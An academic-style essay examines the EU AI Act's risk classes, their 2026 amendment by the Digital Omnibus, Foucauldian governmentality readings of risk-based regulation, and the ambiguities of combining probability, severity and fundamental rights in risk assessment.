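# Risk-based AI regulation and the EU AI Act's risk classes as governmentality

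## The AI Act's risk classes and the ideas used to study them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation (2024/1689), it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws first. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets different duties for each class. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A few uses are illegal, some systems may go on the market only after checks and paperwork, and most face hardly any duties.

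The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a bank that uses the program to hire clerks is a deployer.

### Four classes, and a separate track for models

The top class consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an explanatory page for the public, lists nine of them. One is social scoring, which means using AI to rate people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life because of the score.

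Most of the Act's detail concerns the next class, high-risk systems. One of the Commission's examples is software that sorts CVs for recruiters. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also qualify because its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, keep technical documentation, and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Most Annex III systems also need an entry in an EU database.

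A third group of systems carries transparency duties. The provider of an image generator, for example, must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, labels this class "not regulated", although one light duty applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the class. They must address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly.

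The Commission and the research service both draw the classes as a pyramid, though they name the lower levels differently (the Commission uses "limited risk" where the research service refers to transparency). The Act has separate chapters on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency, but none on minimal risk, a class made up of the systems the other chapters don't cover.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, fall outside the four risk classes. The classes depend on what a system is for, but these models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many systems. The Act therefore regulates them by their capabilities. All their providers must document their models to some extent, and providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation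 used to train them, have further duties. They must notify the Commission and assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Most of the companies concerned have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to do this.

Both tracks can apply to a single product. If a firm builds its CV-sorting program on a large language model it buys from someone else, the model's maker is responsible for the model, and the firm is responsible for the program as a high-risk system.

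### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, distinguishing unacceptable, high and limited risks. The chapter on general-purpose models came later, when the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament changed the text. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this process, on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its negotiating position six days later and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. A proposal organised around intended uses had no obvious place for a product whose users decide what it is for, although the order of events does not prove that ChatGPT led to the new chapter.

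The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July and became part of EU law when it entered into force on 1 August, but most of its rules were to apply later, in stages, so that companies and authorities could prepare.

Preparation for the high-risk class went badly. Its requirements are general, and companies were supposed to meet them by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests. Once these are cited in the Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October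 2026 they had published a single harmonised standard, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed to amend the Act, and the proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Sources disagree about when the legislators adopted it. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. A footnote to the regulation in the Official Journal gives 16 June for the Parliament's vote and 29 June for the Council's decision, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) also gives 29 June. The May date looks like a mistake, perhaps partly because negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and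 it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

Its best-known effect is delay, but it also changed the boundaries of the classes, adding a prohibition at the top. From December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban on intimate images to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A provider breaks the prohibition by offering a system made for this purpose, but also if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks it only by using a system with the aim of making such material.

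Lower down, the Omnibus took some systems out of the high-risk class or out of the Act's direct reach:

- Under the new definition of "safety component", AI that only assists users, saves effort or improves performance in a regulated product does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery moved out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machines, to apply by 2 August 2028.
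- For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does, so that the duplicate duties can fall away.

Several duties also became lighter. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized, may now file simplified technical documentation, as smaller companies already could. A provider who concludes that a system under an Annex III heading poses no significant risk must still register it, but with fewer details than before. However, the Commission's AI Office gained wider powers to supervise systems whose maker also owns the underlying general-purpose model,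 including powers to carry out inspections and impose daily penalty payments.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and on that measure the verdict is fair, since the core requirements for most of those systems survived. The verdict is less fair about the boundaries of the risk classes, because within two years of the Act's publication the legislators had widened the prohibited class and narrowed the high-risk one. They made both changes before there was any experience with the high-risk rules in operation.

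### What applies in December 2026

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applying, including those on models |
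| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

At the end of 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose AI models all apply, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not. The delay is sixteen months for the uses listed in Annex III and twelve for AI in products. Makers of CV-sorting software, which falls under Annex III, therefore have another year to comply.

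The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's text, the provider may also keep selling new units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Because no authority has yet enforced the high-risk requirements, claims about how the high-risk class works rest for now on the wording of the law, official guidance and what companies do to prepare.

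### Risk-based regulation

The Commission used an existing approach, risk-based regulation, in which lawmakers scale the strictness of rules, or regulators scale their attention, to assessed risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) recounts that the approach became popular in Britain during the 1990s, when policymakers believed that excessive regulation was burdening industry. It gave understaffed regulators a reason to concentrate on the worst dangers and offered lighter regulation to companies that posed little danger. Australia's financial supervisor adopted it in 1999, and from the early 2000s it spread through food safety, environmental protection, medicine and banking.

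In 2010, the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin identified five tasks that any risk-based regulator has to perform. It must define the risks, including who or what is at risk, and set a tolerance, the level of risk it will accept. It must then assess the risks, rank them, and allocate resources such as inspectors and money according to the ranking. In European meat inspection, for example, the risk is to public health, inspectors assess it by looking for bacteria such as salmonella, and any animal or carcass that gives cause for concern is examined further.

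Risk regulation is only partly a matter of measurement. Laboratory tests can detect salmonella, but they cannot determine how much food poisoning a country should tolerate or whether animal welfare should also count. Fry points out that regulators make these choices even when they do not acknowledge it.

The label "risk-based" also covers rather different practices. A financial supervisor may rank individual banks and revise the ranking when a bank's condition changes. In the AI Act, legislators ranked whole kinds of use, and did most of the ranking in the text of the law. A CV-sorting program is high-risk because of its purpose, before anyone has examined it. The classes determine how strict the rules are, but not how a national authority with a handful of inspectors will choose which companies to visit.

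### Governmentality

The French philosopher Michel Foucault introduced the term governmentality in lectures in Paris in 1978. It means the ways of thinking and the practical techniques by which states and others steer people's conduct. These include commands and punishments, but Foucault was more interested in methods that work through people's own choices. In Britain, for example, food safety officers score a restaurant's kitchen from zero to five for hygiene, and the restaurant displays the score on a sticker at the door. No official tells diners where to eat, but many avoid restaurants with low scores. The owner of a legal but mediocre kitchen therefore has a reason to do better than the law demands, and will probably start with what the officers score, which includes cleanliness but not the cook's wages. Practical devices of this sort, such as scores, lists, forms and audits, are techniques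 of rule.

Describing the sticker this way draws attention to what it records, whose behaviour it changes, and at what point everyone agrees that enough has been done. The description is not an objection to the sticker, which may prevent some people from falling ill.

A risk class can be described in the same way. A firm that writes CV-sorting software looks through Annex III, finds recruitment there, and begins to keep records, test its data for bias and put someone in charge of compliance. It does this before any authority contacts it, and in this case before the rules apply. A firm that does not find its product in the Act's lists can carry on as before.

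The classes raise two questions. The first is what they make visible and invisible. A high-risk system leaves documents, assessments and database entries that officials, and to some extent the public, can consult, while a minimal-risk system leaves almost none, whatever it does to the people who encounter it. The second is whether the classes can handle catastrophic risk, the possibility of extreme and perhaps irreversible harm whose probability is low or unknown. Meat inspectors can use a long record of past outbreaks to judge how likely the next one is. No such record exists for a disaster that has not yet happened, but a method that ranks dangers by probability and severity still has to rank it.

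## Governmentality: risk as a way of governing conduct

### Theft, smallpox and the AI Act

In his 1978 lecture course *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault uses theft to distinguish three ways of exercising power. In the simplest, a sovereign's law forbids stealing and fixes a punishment, such as hanging or a fine. The law divides acts into the permitted and the prohibited.

Discipline adds supervision and correction to the same law. Inspectors try to spot likely thieves before they steal, and prisons put convicted thieves to work in the hope of reforming them.

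Security, in Foucault's sense, treats theft as something that happens in a population at a certain rate. Officials ask how many thefts to expect in a town, what they cost, and what it would cost to prevent them. Past some point, further policing costs more than the thefts it would stop, so officials tolerate the remaining thefts. They aim for an optimal average, with "a bandwidth of the acceptable" around it.

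Foucault finds the same pattern in medicine. Medieval laws and rituals separated lepers from everyone else. Plague regulations controlled when people in infected towns could go out and what they ate, and required them to open their homes to inspectors. The smallpox campaigns of the eighteenth century relied on statistics about how many people caught the disease, at what age, how many died, and how likely an inoculated person was to die anyway.

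These three coexist rather than succeed one another in history. Security depends on laws to authorise it and surveillance to supply its figures, so it tends to produce more of both. Older penal law also contained some security. For example, courts could sentence a servant to death for a tiny theft from the master's house, and Foucault argues that such thefts mattered only because they were so likely.

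The AI Act contains all three. It forbids social scoring, as a penal law forbids theft. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records and open them to inspectors. The scheme as a whole accepts some harm to spare industry some costs, which is how security works. The match is poor in one respect, because eighteenth-century doctors could count smallpox deaths, while the legislators who put recruitment software in Annex III had no comparable count of the applicants it had harmed. They relied on judgement, so it would be a mistake to call the Act government by statistics.

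The usual short definition of governmentality, "the conduct of conduct", comes from a later text, which *Tracing Foucault’s Evolving Concept of Subjectivation* identifies as the 1982 essay *The Subject and Power*. In it, Foucault (1982) plays on two senses of a French verb, to lead others and to behave. To govern is to "structure the possible field of action of others". Power of this kind works only on people who could do otherwise. In Foucault's example, a slave in chains is under physical constraint only. The maker of CV-sorting software is free in the relevant sense because it can redesign the program to fall outside Annex III or leave the European market, and the Act changes the consequences of each choice.

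Rose and Miller (1992) recall Foucault's complaint that political thought had still not "cut off the king's head", meaning that it still pictured power as a ruler's command. Taking this complaint seriously means looking beyond the Commission and the courts to the engineers who write technical standards and the consultants who sell compliance advice, since they also steer what providers do.

### Dean's four questions

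Foucault left no extended account of how to carry out such a study, as Lait (2010), in *Mitchell Dean, Governmentality*, points out. The sociologist Mitchell Dean's book *Governmentality* (1999) was among the first to supply one. Not everybody thought the foundations could bear it: *Reviews* (2000), a law journal's notice of the book, remarks that Dean and like-minded scholars had built something close to an alternative political theory on one "decidedly tentative lecture". Dean asks four questions about any regime of government, and for the high-risk class the answers are roughly these:

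- What does it make visible? Software that ranks job applicants, through its technical file and its entry in an EU database.
- What knowledge does it use? Mostly product-safety engineering, with some statistics for the bias tests and some human rights law.
- What techniques does it rely on? The list in Annex III, the risk management process and the conformity assessment.
- What kinds of person or organisation does it form? Providers and deployers, and the compliance staff who work for them.

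Forming persons is an ordinary process. Before the Act, a small firm might have thought of itself as a seller of office software. Once it calls itself the provider of a high-risk system, it hires different people and worries about different things.

Dean applies the same approach to risk in *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (online 2009), a chapter in a collection that Deborah Lupton edited. "There is no such thing as risk in reality," Dean writes. Risk is a way of ordering reality so that people can calculate it and govern by it, so for Dean its importance lies in what people attach it to. A house fire, for instance, is an event that becomes a risk when an insurer groups the house with thousands of others, works out how often such houses burn, and sets a premium. If the owner then fits a smoke alarm to get a discount, the insurer has changed the owner's conduct without giving an order.

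Dean takes this starting point from François Ewald, a historian of insurance, who held that nothing is a risk in itself but anything can become one, depending on how people analyse the danger. Robert Castel, a sociologist of psychiatry, described a shift from judging whether a particular patient was dangerous to managing combinations of risk factors, which can single out people no doctor has met. In *Risk, power and crime prevention*, the criminologist O'Malley (1992) rejected the idea that such methods spread because they are more efficient, and argued that where they take hold depends largely on how political programmes fare.

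### The argument that risk classes are a technique of rule

From these ideas one can build an argument that the sorting of AI into classes is already a way of ruling, and more than a preparation for it:

1. A risk class does not exist before somebody does the classifying.
2. Classifying changes what the people and firms concerned do.
3. It gives some kinds of expert more say than others.
4. So the law helps to make the field that it governs.

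Before the Commission's proposal, software for sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing asylum claims had different makers and critics. Annex III grouped these systems into a single high-risk class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this classification as a balancing decision that weighs a system's potential harm to health, safety and fundamental rights alongside its intended purpose. The outcome can change even when the software does not, as it did in 2026 when the Omnibus removed some assistive AI from the high-risk class.

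A realist would reply that legislators grouped these systems because they have something in common. Each can deprive a person of something important, often without an explanation, and could do so before anyone wrote Annex III. Similarly, biologists defined the class of mammals, but that doesn't make whales a product of biology. This reply refutes the view that the class is arbitrary, but it does not refute a weaker version of the premise. Even if the similarities are real, somebody has to decide which of them count and where to draw the line.

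The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people react to the classes that others put them in. Software makers similarly react to the classes that their products are put in. The Act lets a provider argue that a system under an Annex III heading poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A firm whose program ranks job applicants therefore has a reason to sell one that only converts CVs into a standard format.

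It is hard to show that the class has this effect. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can compare firms before and after. A recruitment firm also has other reasons to test for bias, including discrimination law and customers who fear lawsuits. Even if conduct does change, the duties alone might explain the change, since a law that put the same duties on every AI system would change conduct too. But that law would give makers no reason to keep their products just outside a boundary. For now, it is only a prediction that makers will remove features until their products escape the high-risk class and that many products will end up just outside it, which would be an effect of the class itself.

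The claim about experts already has more support. Recruiters, trade unions and rejected applicants could all help judge whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, but a conformity assessment gives most weight to people who can write test protocols and technical files. Legislators relied on these people so heavily that they postponed the high-risk rules when the standards bodies missed their deadlines.

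Politicians wrote Annex III, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, and they changed the Act's timetable, but engineers will largely decide what a recruitment firm has to do to comply. Any law on a technical subject relies on technical experts, and lift passengers do not usually mind that engineers write the lift standards. But a lift standard mostly has to settle what load a cable can bear, whereas a standard on bias has to settle how much inequality between groups is tolerable, and engineering training is not much help with that.

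The AI Act has helped to make "high-risk AI" a field in which firms can specialise and lawyers can give advice. It did not create the industry, since companies also sell CV-sorting software in places without such a law. Its effect on the field is modest, and it is only partly responsible for the field's existence.

### Studies that apply Foucault to the Act

Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, compare the AI Act with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body. They drew some themes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and others from "techno-governmentality", their term for Foucault's idea of governmentality applied to information technology. They tested this list of themes on 10 to 15 per cent of the text, then coded both documents line by line.

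They find plenty of Kant's language in the Act, which calls for "human-centric" technology, condemns manipulation as contrary to human dignity, and requires people who use deepfakes to disclose it. But they argue that in practice the Act manages populations through surveillance, classification and risk assessment. One example is real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. According to the Act's preamble, this can create a feeling of constant surveillance, yet the Act does not ban it in all cases. They also object that the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which makes respect for rights a condition for selling a product. They propose letting the affected public decide what counts as acceptable risk.

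Hasib and Eko ask "to what extent" the documents reflect the two theories, but their method can show only that both kinds of language occur in the Act, not how much of each there is. They give no counts and no measure of agreement between coders, and a list of themes taken from two theories is likely to turn up passages that fit both. The theme closest to the risk classes has no finding of its own, because the Act's entry under "Risk-Based Regulation" in their comparison table repeats the entry on privacy, fairness and security word for word.

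Hasib and Eko also quote the Act's warning that AI systems for deciding who gets public benefits can seriously affect people's livelihoods. They wrongly take this as a sign that the Act governs by sorting populations. The Act sorts the software that is used to sort claimants, and it puts duties on the software's makers partly because of the danger described in that passage.

Calling the combination of moral language and risk management a paradox makes it sound stranger than it is. In *The Birth of Biopolitics*, his 1979 lectures, Foucault describes two approaches to limiting government that have coexisted in Europe since around 1800. One begins with the rights that people hold against any ruler. The other judges each measure by whether it is useful and at what point it becomes harmful. Foucault thinks the two have different origins and remain distinct, but that a state can connect them. A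 law that protects fundamental rights and is also designed not to burden harmless software is an ordinary example of this combination.

In *Risky Applications*, an earlier conference paper on the Commission's 2021 proposal, Galan and Schmidt focus more closely on the risk classes. They take a genealogical approach, which for Foucault means asking how a concept came to have its present meaning and effects. They see a continuum between the Act and older EU law on product safety. They stress that developers often understand the technology better than officials do, so the private bodies that write technical standards help to define the risk. Their abstract describes planned analysis more than results, and the proposal it concerns had no chapter on general-purpose models. Later problems with the standards support their view of how much the law depends on private bodies, but do not show that those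 bodies define risk to suit industry.

### Capture, risk society and systems theory

If they did, that would be evidence of industry capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own interests. A theory of capture needs people with motives, such as a lobbyist whose draft amendment saves a client money. The governmentality reading could be true even if every lobbyist had failed. (It does not need a theory of official motives either, though others have offered one. Regine Paul, for example, connects the Commission's choice of a risk-based approach with its wish for a competitive European AI market.)

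The Omnibus's narrower definition of "safety component" would make a good test between capture and governmentality. If company submissions contain the new wording, and officials adopted it against the advice of their own experts, capture is the better explanation. It would favour governmentality if companies and consumer groups fought over which systems belong in which class but never questioned the use of risk classes, because the classes would then have shaped the thinking of people with opposed interests. Both explanations could also be right.

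The sociologist Ulrich Beck's theory of the risk society concerns the dangers themselves. Beck argued in the 1980s that industrial progress had begun producing hazards, such as nuclear accidents, that nobody could calculate or insure against. In *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects*, O'Malley (2013) finds Beck's language alarmist and restates his claim as a move from governing through risk to governing through uncertainty. In *Governmentality and Risk*, O'Malley (2008) objects that Beck treats risk as a single thing, while studies of governmentality emphasise how many forms it takes and how differently they affect the people under them. In *Risk, uncertainty and governance*, O'Malley (2004) treats uncertainty, too, as a technique for governing rather than a natural state of things. Governments can act without numerical estimates, for instance through precaution or pre-emption.

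Insurance might help to decide between Beck's account and that of Ewald and O'Malley. If insurers refused to cover AI because they could not price the losses, that would support Beck. If they sold policies and gave discounts to firms with good AI Act paperwork, that would fit Ewald and O'Malley's account much better.

Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, saw society as a set of systems, such as law, politics and the economy, each dealing with events in its own terms. He also distinguished risk from danger. A possible loss is a risk to those who trace it to their own decision, and a danger to those who trace it to something outside their control. A bank that buys CV-sorting software runs the risk of hiring badly, while an applicant faces the danger of a wrongful rejection. Isabel Kusche has analysed the AI Act from this standpoint.

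Luhmann's theory implies that lawyers and engineers would keep meaning different things by "high-risk" however long they worked under the same Act. The governmentality reading suggests that shared forms and audits would bring their practice closer together. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people over several years, but the results would not clearly favor one theory, because Dean expects attempts at government to miss their aims and might accept either outcome.

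### Does the reading fit every law?

A critic may say that we learn nothing about AI from the four-step argument if it applies equally well to lorry licences. Driving licences also come in classes. The law created the class for lorry drivers, and that class changes what drivers do and gives authority to examiners.

The critic is right about the argument in its general form, so a governmentality reading of the AI Act has to rest on the Act's details. An examiner tests every lorry driver, whereas for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the Act steers the firm largely through the firm's own examination of its product. This self-assessment is much closer to what Foucault meant by governing than the ban on social scoring, which a traditional theory of law and punishment explains well. The governmentality reading therefore fits some parts of the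 Act better than others.

Lait reports a related criticism, which Dean shares, that much of the literature on governmentality repeats the formulas of liberal government instead of analysing them. A study that only lists the Act's techniques paraphrases the Act in the same way. Dean responds by looking for gaps between a programme and what happens in practice, because attempts to direct conduct frequently fail. The delay in the standards is one such gap.

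Dean's point that programmes often fail makes the governmentality reading hard to test. If the EU AI Act's risk classes change what firms do, the reading seems confirmed, and if they do not, that fits the reading too. To test it, a researcher has to say in advance which effects the classes should have, such as a cluster of products just outside the high-risk boundary, and count their absence as evidence against the reading.

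### Fraser's criticism

The political philosopher Nancy Fraser also objected in 1981 that Foucault describes power almost everywhere and plainly wants people to resist some of it, but offers no standard for deciding which. She asked why struggle is better than submission. The same problem affects a governmentality reading of the AI Act. A public register of high-risk software and a secret police file on dissidents are both techniques for making things visible, but that description doesn't explain why the police file is worse.

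Foucault never claimed to supply such a standard. In his opening lecture of 1978, he offers only conditional advice, identifying some key points and blockages for those who want to struggle. These are "tactical pointers", and the people who use them must bring their own reasons. *Foucault Today* (Rabinow and Rose, 2003) begins with Foucault's remark distinguishing critique from complaint. On this view, a critic's job is to bring out the unexamined assumptions behind practices that most people accept. In his 1982 essay, Foucault adds a reason for doing so, arguing that no society could exist without power relations, but that this does not make any existing arrangement necessary.

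These replies explain why Foucault declined to give a standard, but one is still needed. Exposing an assumption is useful mainly when there might be something wrong with it. A legislator deciding whether exam-marking software should stay in the high-risk class needs to know whether pupils would be worse off without the duties that class imposes, and a description of techniques cannot settle that.

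Hasib and Eko pair Foucault with Kant because, in their view, relying on Kant alone would mean taking official language at face value, while relying on Foucault alone might mean undervaluing a sincere commitment to rights. One could also pair Foucault with a different standard and judge the Act's risk classes by human rights law, or by the harm they prevent for each euro that companies spend. These standards would sometimes lead to conflicting verdicts.

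### Why a made category can cover a real danger

The dangers covered by the Act's "high-risk" category can be real even if officials made up the category, so Dean's statement that there is no risk in reality does not imply that the Act protects people from nothing. The clerks who compiled smallpox tables had to choose the age groups and decide which deaths to include. Different choices would have produced different tables, but smallpox would have killed the same people. Ewald's formula allows for this, because a risk that depends on how somebody analyses a danger presupposes a danger to analyse.

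Foucault also separates the questions in his historical work. He describes this work as a history of veridiction, the rules that determine which statements can count as true at a given time. Such a history can explain how nineteenth-century doctors came to speak with authority about sex, but it does not establish that they were wrong. When Foucault says they said many stupid things, he relies on later knowledge.

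The history of a category can still give reason to doubt it. If the drafters of Annex III had included a use because of a single newspaper story, or left one out because the makers of those systems lobbied well, there would be less reason to trust the list on that use. Somebody would still have to examine the use itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

Dean also concludes that it is not possible to speak of incalculable risks, which follows if risk is defined as a way of making things calculable. But an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill a great many people even if no one had quantified or classified that possibility beforehand.

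## Risk: combining probability, severity and fundamental rights

The AI Act's definition of risk looks like a formula. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, shows that Article 3(2) combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers think about risk in the same way, and they can often estimate both. A lift manufacturer knows roughly how often a certain brake fails and what happens to the passengers when it does.

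The Act applies this definition to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The rights in the EU's Charter include human dignity, free expression and a fair trial. The definition leaves open which event the probability refers to and over what period, whose view of severity counts, and what "combination" means.

The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk". The definition included the intensity and duration of the effects, and whether they could reach one person, many people or a particular group. The final Act does not define the phrase, although a provider's right to opt out of the high-risk class depends on it.

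The Commission has not published a method for calculating risk either. In August 2026, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall reported in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that they had found none in any Commission document from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines. The general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instruct providers to look at what a system is for and compare it with examples, but give no method of calculation.

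### Probability of what?

Gasiola and colleagues show that a probability is ambiguous until somebody specifies the event it refers to. In their example, a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain can mean that it rains on 40 of every 100 days like the one forecast, or that rain is certain and will fall for about 40 per cent of the day.

The same ambiguity affects AI. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and holds a million conversations a year. The probability that a particular conversation does harm is 0.00001. The probability that at least one conversation does harm during the year is above 0.9999, and the expected number of harmful conversations is ten. Both probabilities fit the definition of risk in Article 3(2).

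The probability of a harm is even harder to estimate when testers have never observed it. Suppose a developer runs 300 test conversations and all of them are harmless. A frequentist, who estimates probability from observed frequency, may put the probability of harm at zero. A Bayesian, who updates a prior belief on the evidence, would put it at about 0.003 if the prior treated every probability as equally likely. A cautious regulator might prefer the upper 95 per cent confidence bound of about 0.01, which is roughly the highest probability that the tests have not ruled out.

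These choices affect how much testing firms do. After 30 harmless conversations, the frequentist's estimate is still zero, while the cautious regulator's upper bound is almost 0.1. If authorities accept observed frequencies, a firm with this result gains nothing by testing more, and further tests might reveal harm. Gasiola and colleagues warn about this incentive. Using an upper bound reverses it, because each additional harmless test lowers the figure. Gasiola and colleagues don't favour any single interpretation, and suggest asking for estimates under several.

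Some events have no useful frequency at all, such as the use of an AI system to make a biological weapon.

### Two systems, two rankings

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they could disagree about how to combine them. Take two invented systems, with severity measured on some agreed scale:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Severity of harm | 2 | 300 |
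| Probability × severity | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, a kind of average. For a system that can cause several harms, one multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds the results: $\sum_E P(E) \times s(E)$. By this rule, A is the riskier system. If the high-risk class began at 0.35, it would include A but not B, although B can do 150 times as much damage. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of expected risk.

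The ranking is also fragile. If B's true probability were 0.0014 instead of 0.001, its expected harm would be 0.42 and B would rank above A. Telling those two probabilities apart would take tens of thousands of trials.

A severity-first rule ranks B above A. In the version that Gasiola and colleagues describe, the regulator sets a cut-off for severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems above it. With a cut-off of 100, the regulator drops A and estimates the probability only for B. This saves effort, since probability is usually harder to estimate than severity. A probability-first rule with a cut-off of 0.01 would instead drop B before anyone assessed how severe its harm could be.

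A regulator that screens for severity first still has to choose a second test. If it multiplies probability by severity and keeps the threshold of 0.35, B fails that test and neither system is high-risk. To catch B, the second test has to be easier to meet. The rule also has a drawback, because it excludes A no matter how many people use it. If each of a million users has a 0.2 chance of a small harm, the total may well exceed any harm B is likely to cause.

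### Gasiola, Cen and Zufall's two steps

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes sense as two acts of balancing, with severity considered before probability.

The first step weighs the harm a system could do to people's rights against the purpose it serves. For example, the Act prohibits software that infers emotions from employees' faces at work, except for medical or safety purposes, where it treats the software as high-risk. The technology and the intrusion can be the same in both cases, so the purpose accounts for the difference in class. This step produces an estimate of the risk the system would pose if nobody regulated it.

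In the second step, legislators weigh how much a rule would reduce risk against the burden it would place on providers, deployers and regulators. They can avoid a risk by banning the system, reduce it by imposing requirements, or accept it. They should choose the lightest class that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

Their evidence for the severity-first reading is that multiplying probability by severity cannot alone explain the Act. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, but it does not depend on how likely harm is on a given day. They also say that Annex III lists only uses with severe effects, and that a low probability of harm can later exempt a particular system from the high-risk class.

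This reading fits the prohibitions better than it fits Annex III. Legislators published no severity scores, so nobody can check whether every use on the list is worse than every use they left off. The opt-out is also a poor example of reassessing probability because, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, it depends on the tasks a system is meant to perform, such as preparatory work. A preparatory task may be less likely to hurt anyone, but the provider does not have to estimate how much less. Gasiola and colleagues describe a method that a consistent legislator could have used. Their description is valuable for future decisions, but it is not good evidence that the legislators of 2024 used the method.

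They warn that firms may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower class. This warning does not depend on the severity-first reading. A's maker could argue for severity first, because a severity of 2 is trivial, and B's maker could argue for multiplication, because 0.3 is below the threshold. Each would be using a respectable method, and neither system would be classed as high-risk.

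Providers have limited room for risk hacking in practice. A firm that sells CV-sorting software generally cannot use its own risk calculations to escape Annex III, because its product is high-risk by default and national authorities can challenge an opt-out. Risk hacking remains a prediction, but it is more plausible once a system is in the high-risk class, when the provider itself assesses the remaining dangers and decides what to do about them.

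### Can a fundamental right be a quantity?

Many fundamental rights lack the agreed numerical scale of severity that the discussion so far has assumed. The Commission said in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

Courts sometimes put a monetary value on violations of fundamental rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues cite the case as evidence that money can measure some violations. But damages compensate for a past wrong without making it lawful to repeat, so the judgment is a weak basis for deciding in advance how much risk to allow.

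The severity of a violation also depends on whose perspective one takes. A wrongful rejection is a nuisance for a job applicant with three other offers and a disaster for one whose visa depends on finding work.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms with coarse grades such as low, medium and high instead of pricing them. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a firm's freedom to do business, it reveals part of such a ranking, and further rulings reveal more. Ranking avoids the problem of units, but it shows only that B's harm is worse than A's, not how much worse. Severities of 2 for A and 5 for B fit the ranking, and so do 2 and 1,000, but A's expected harm is larger in the first case and B's in the second. A ranking is therefore enough to put severity first, but not to calculate the expected harm that also forms part of their balancing analysis.

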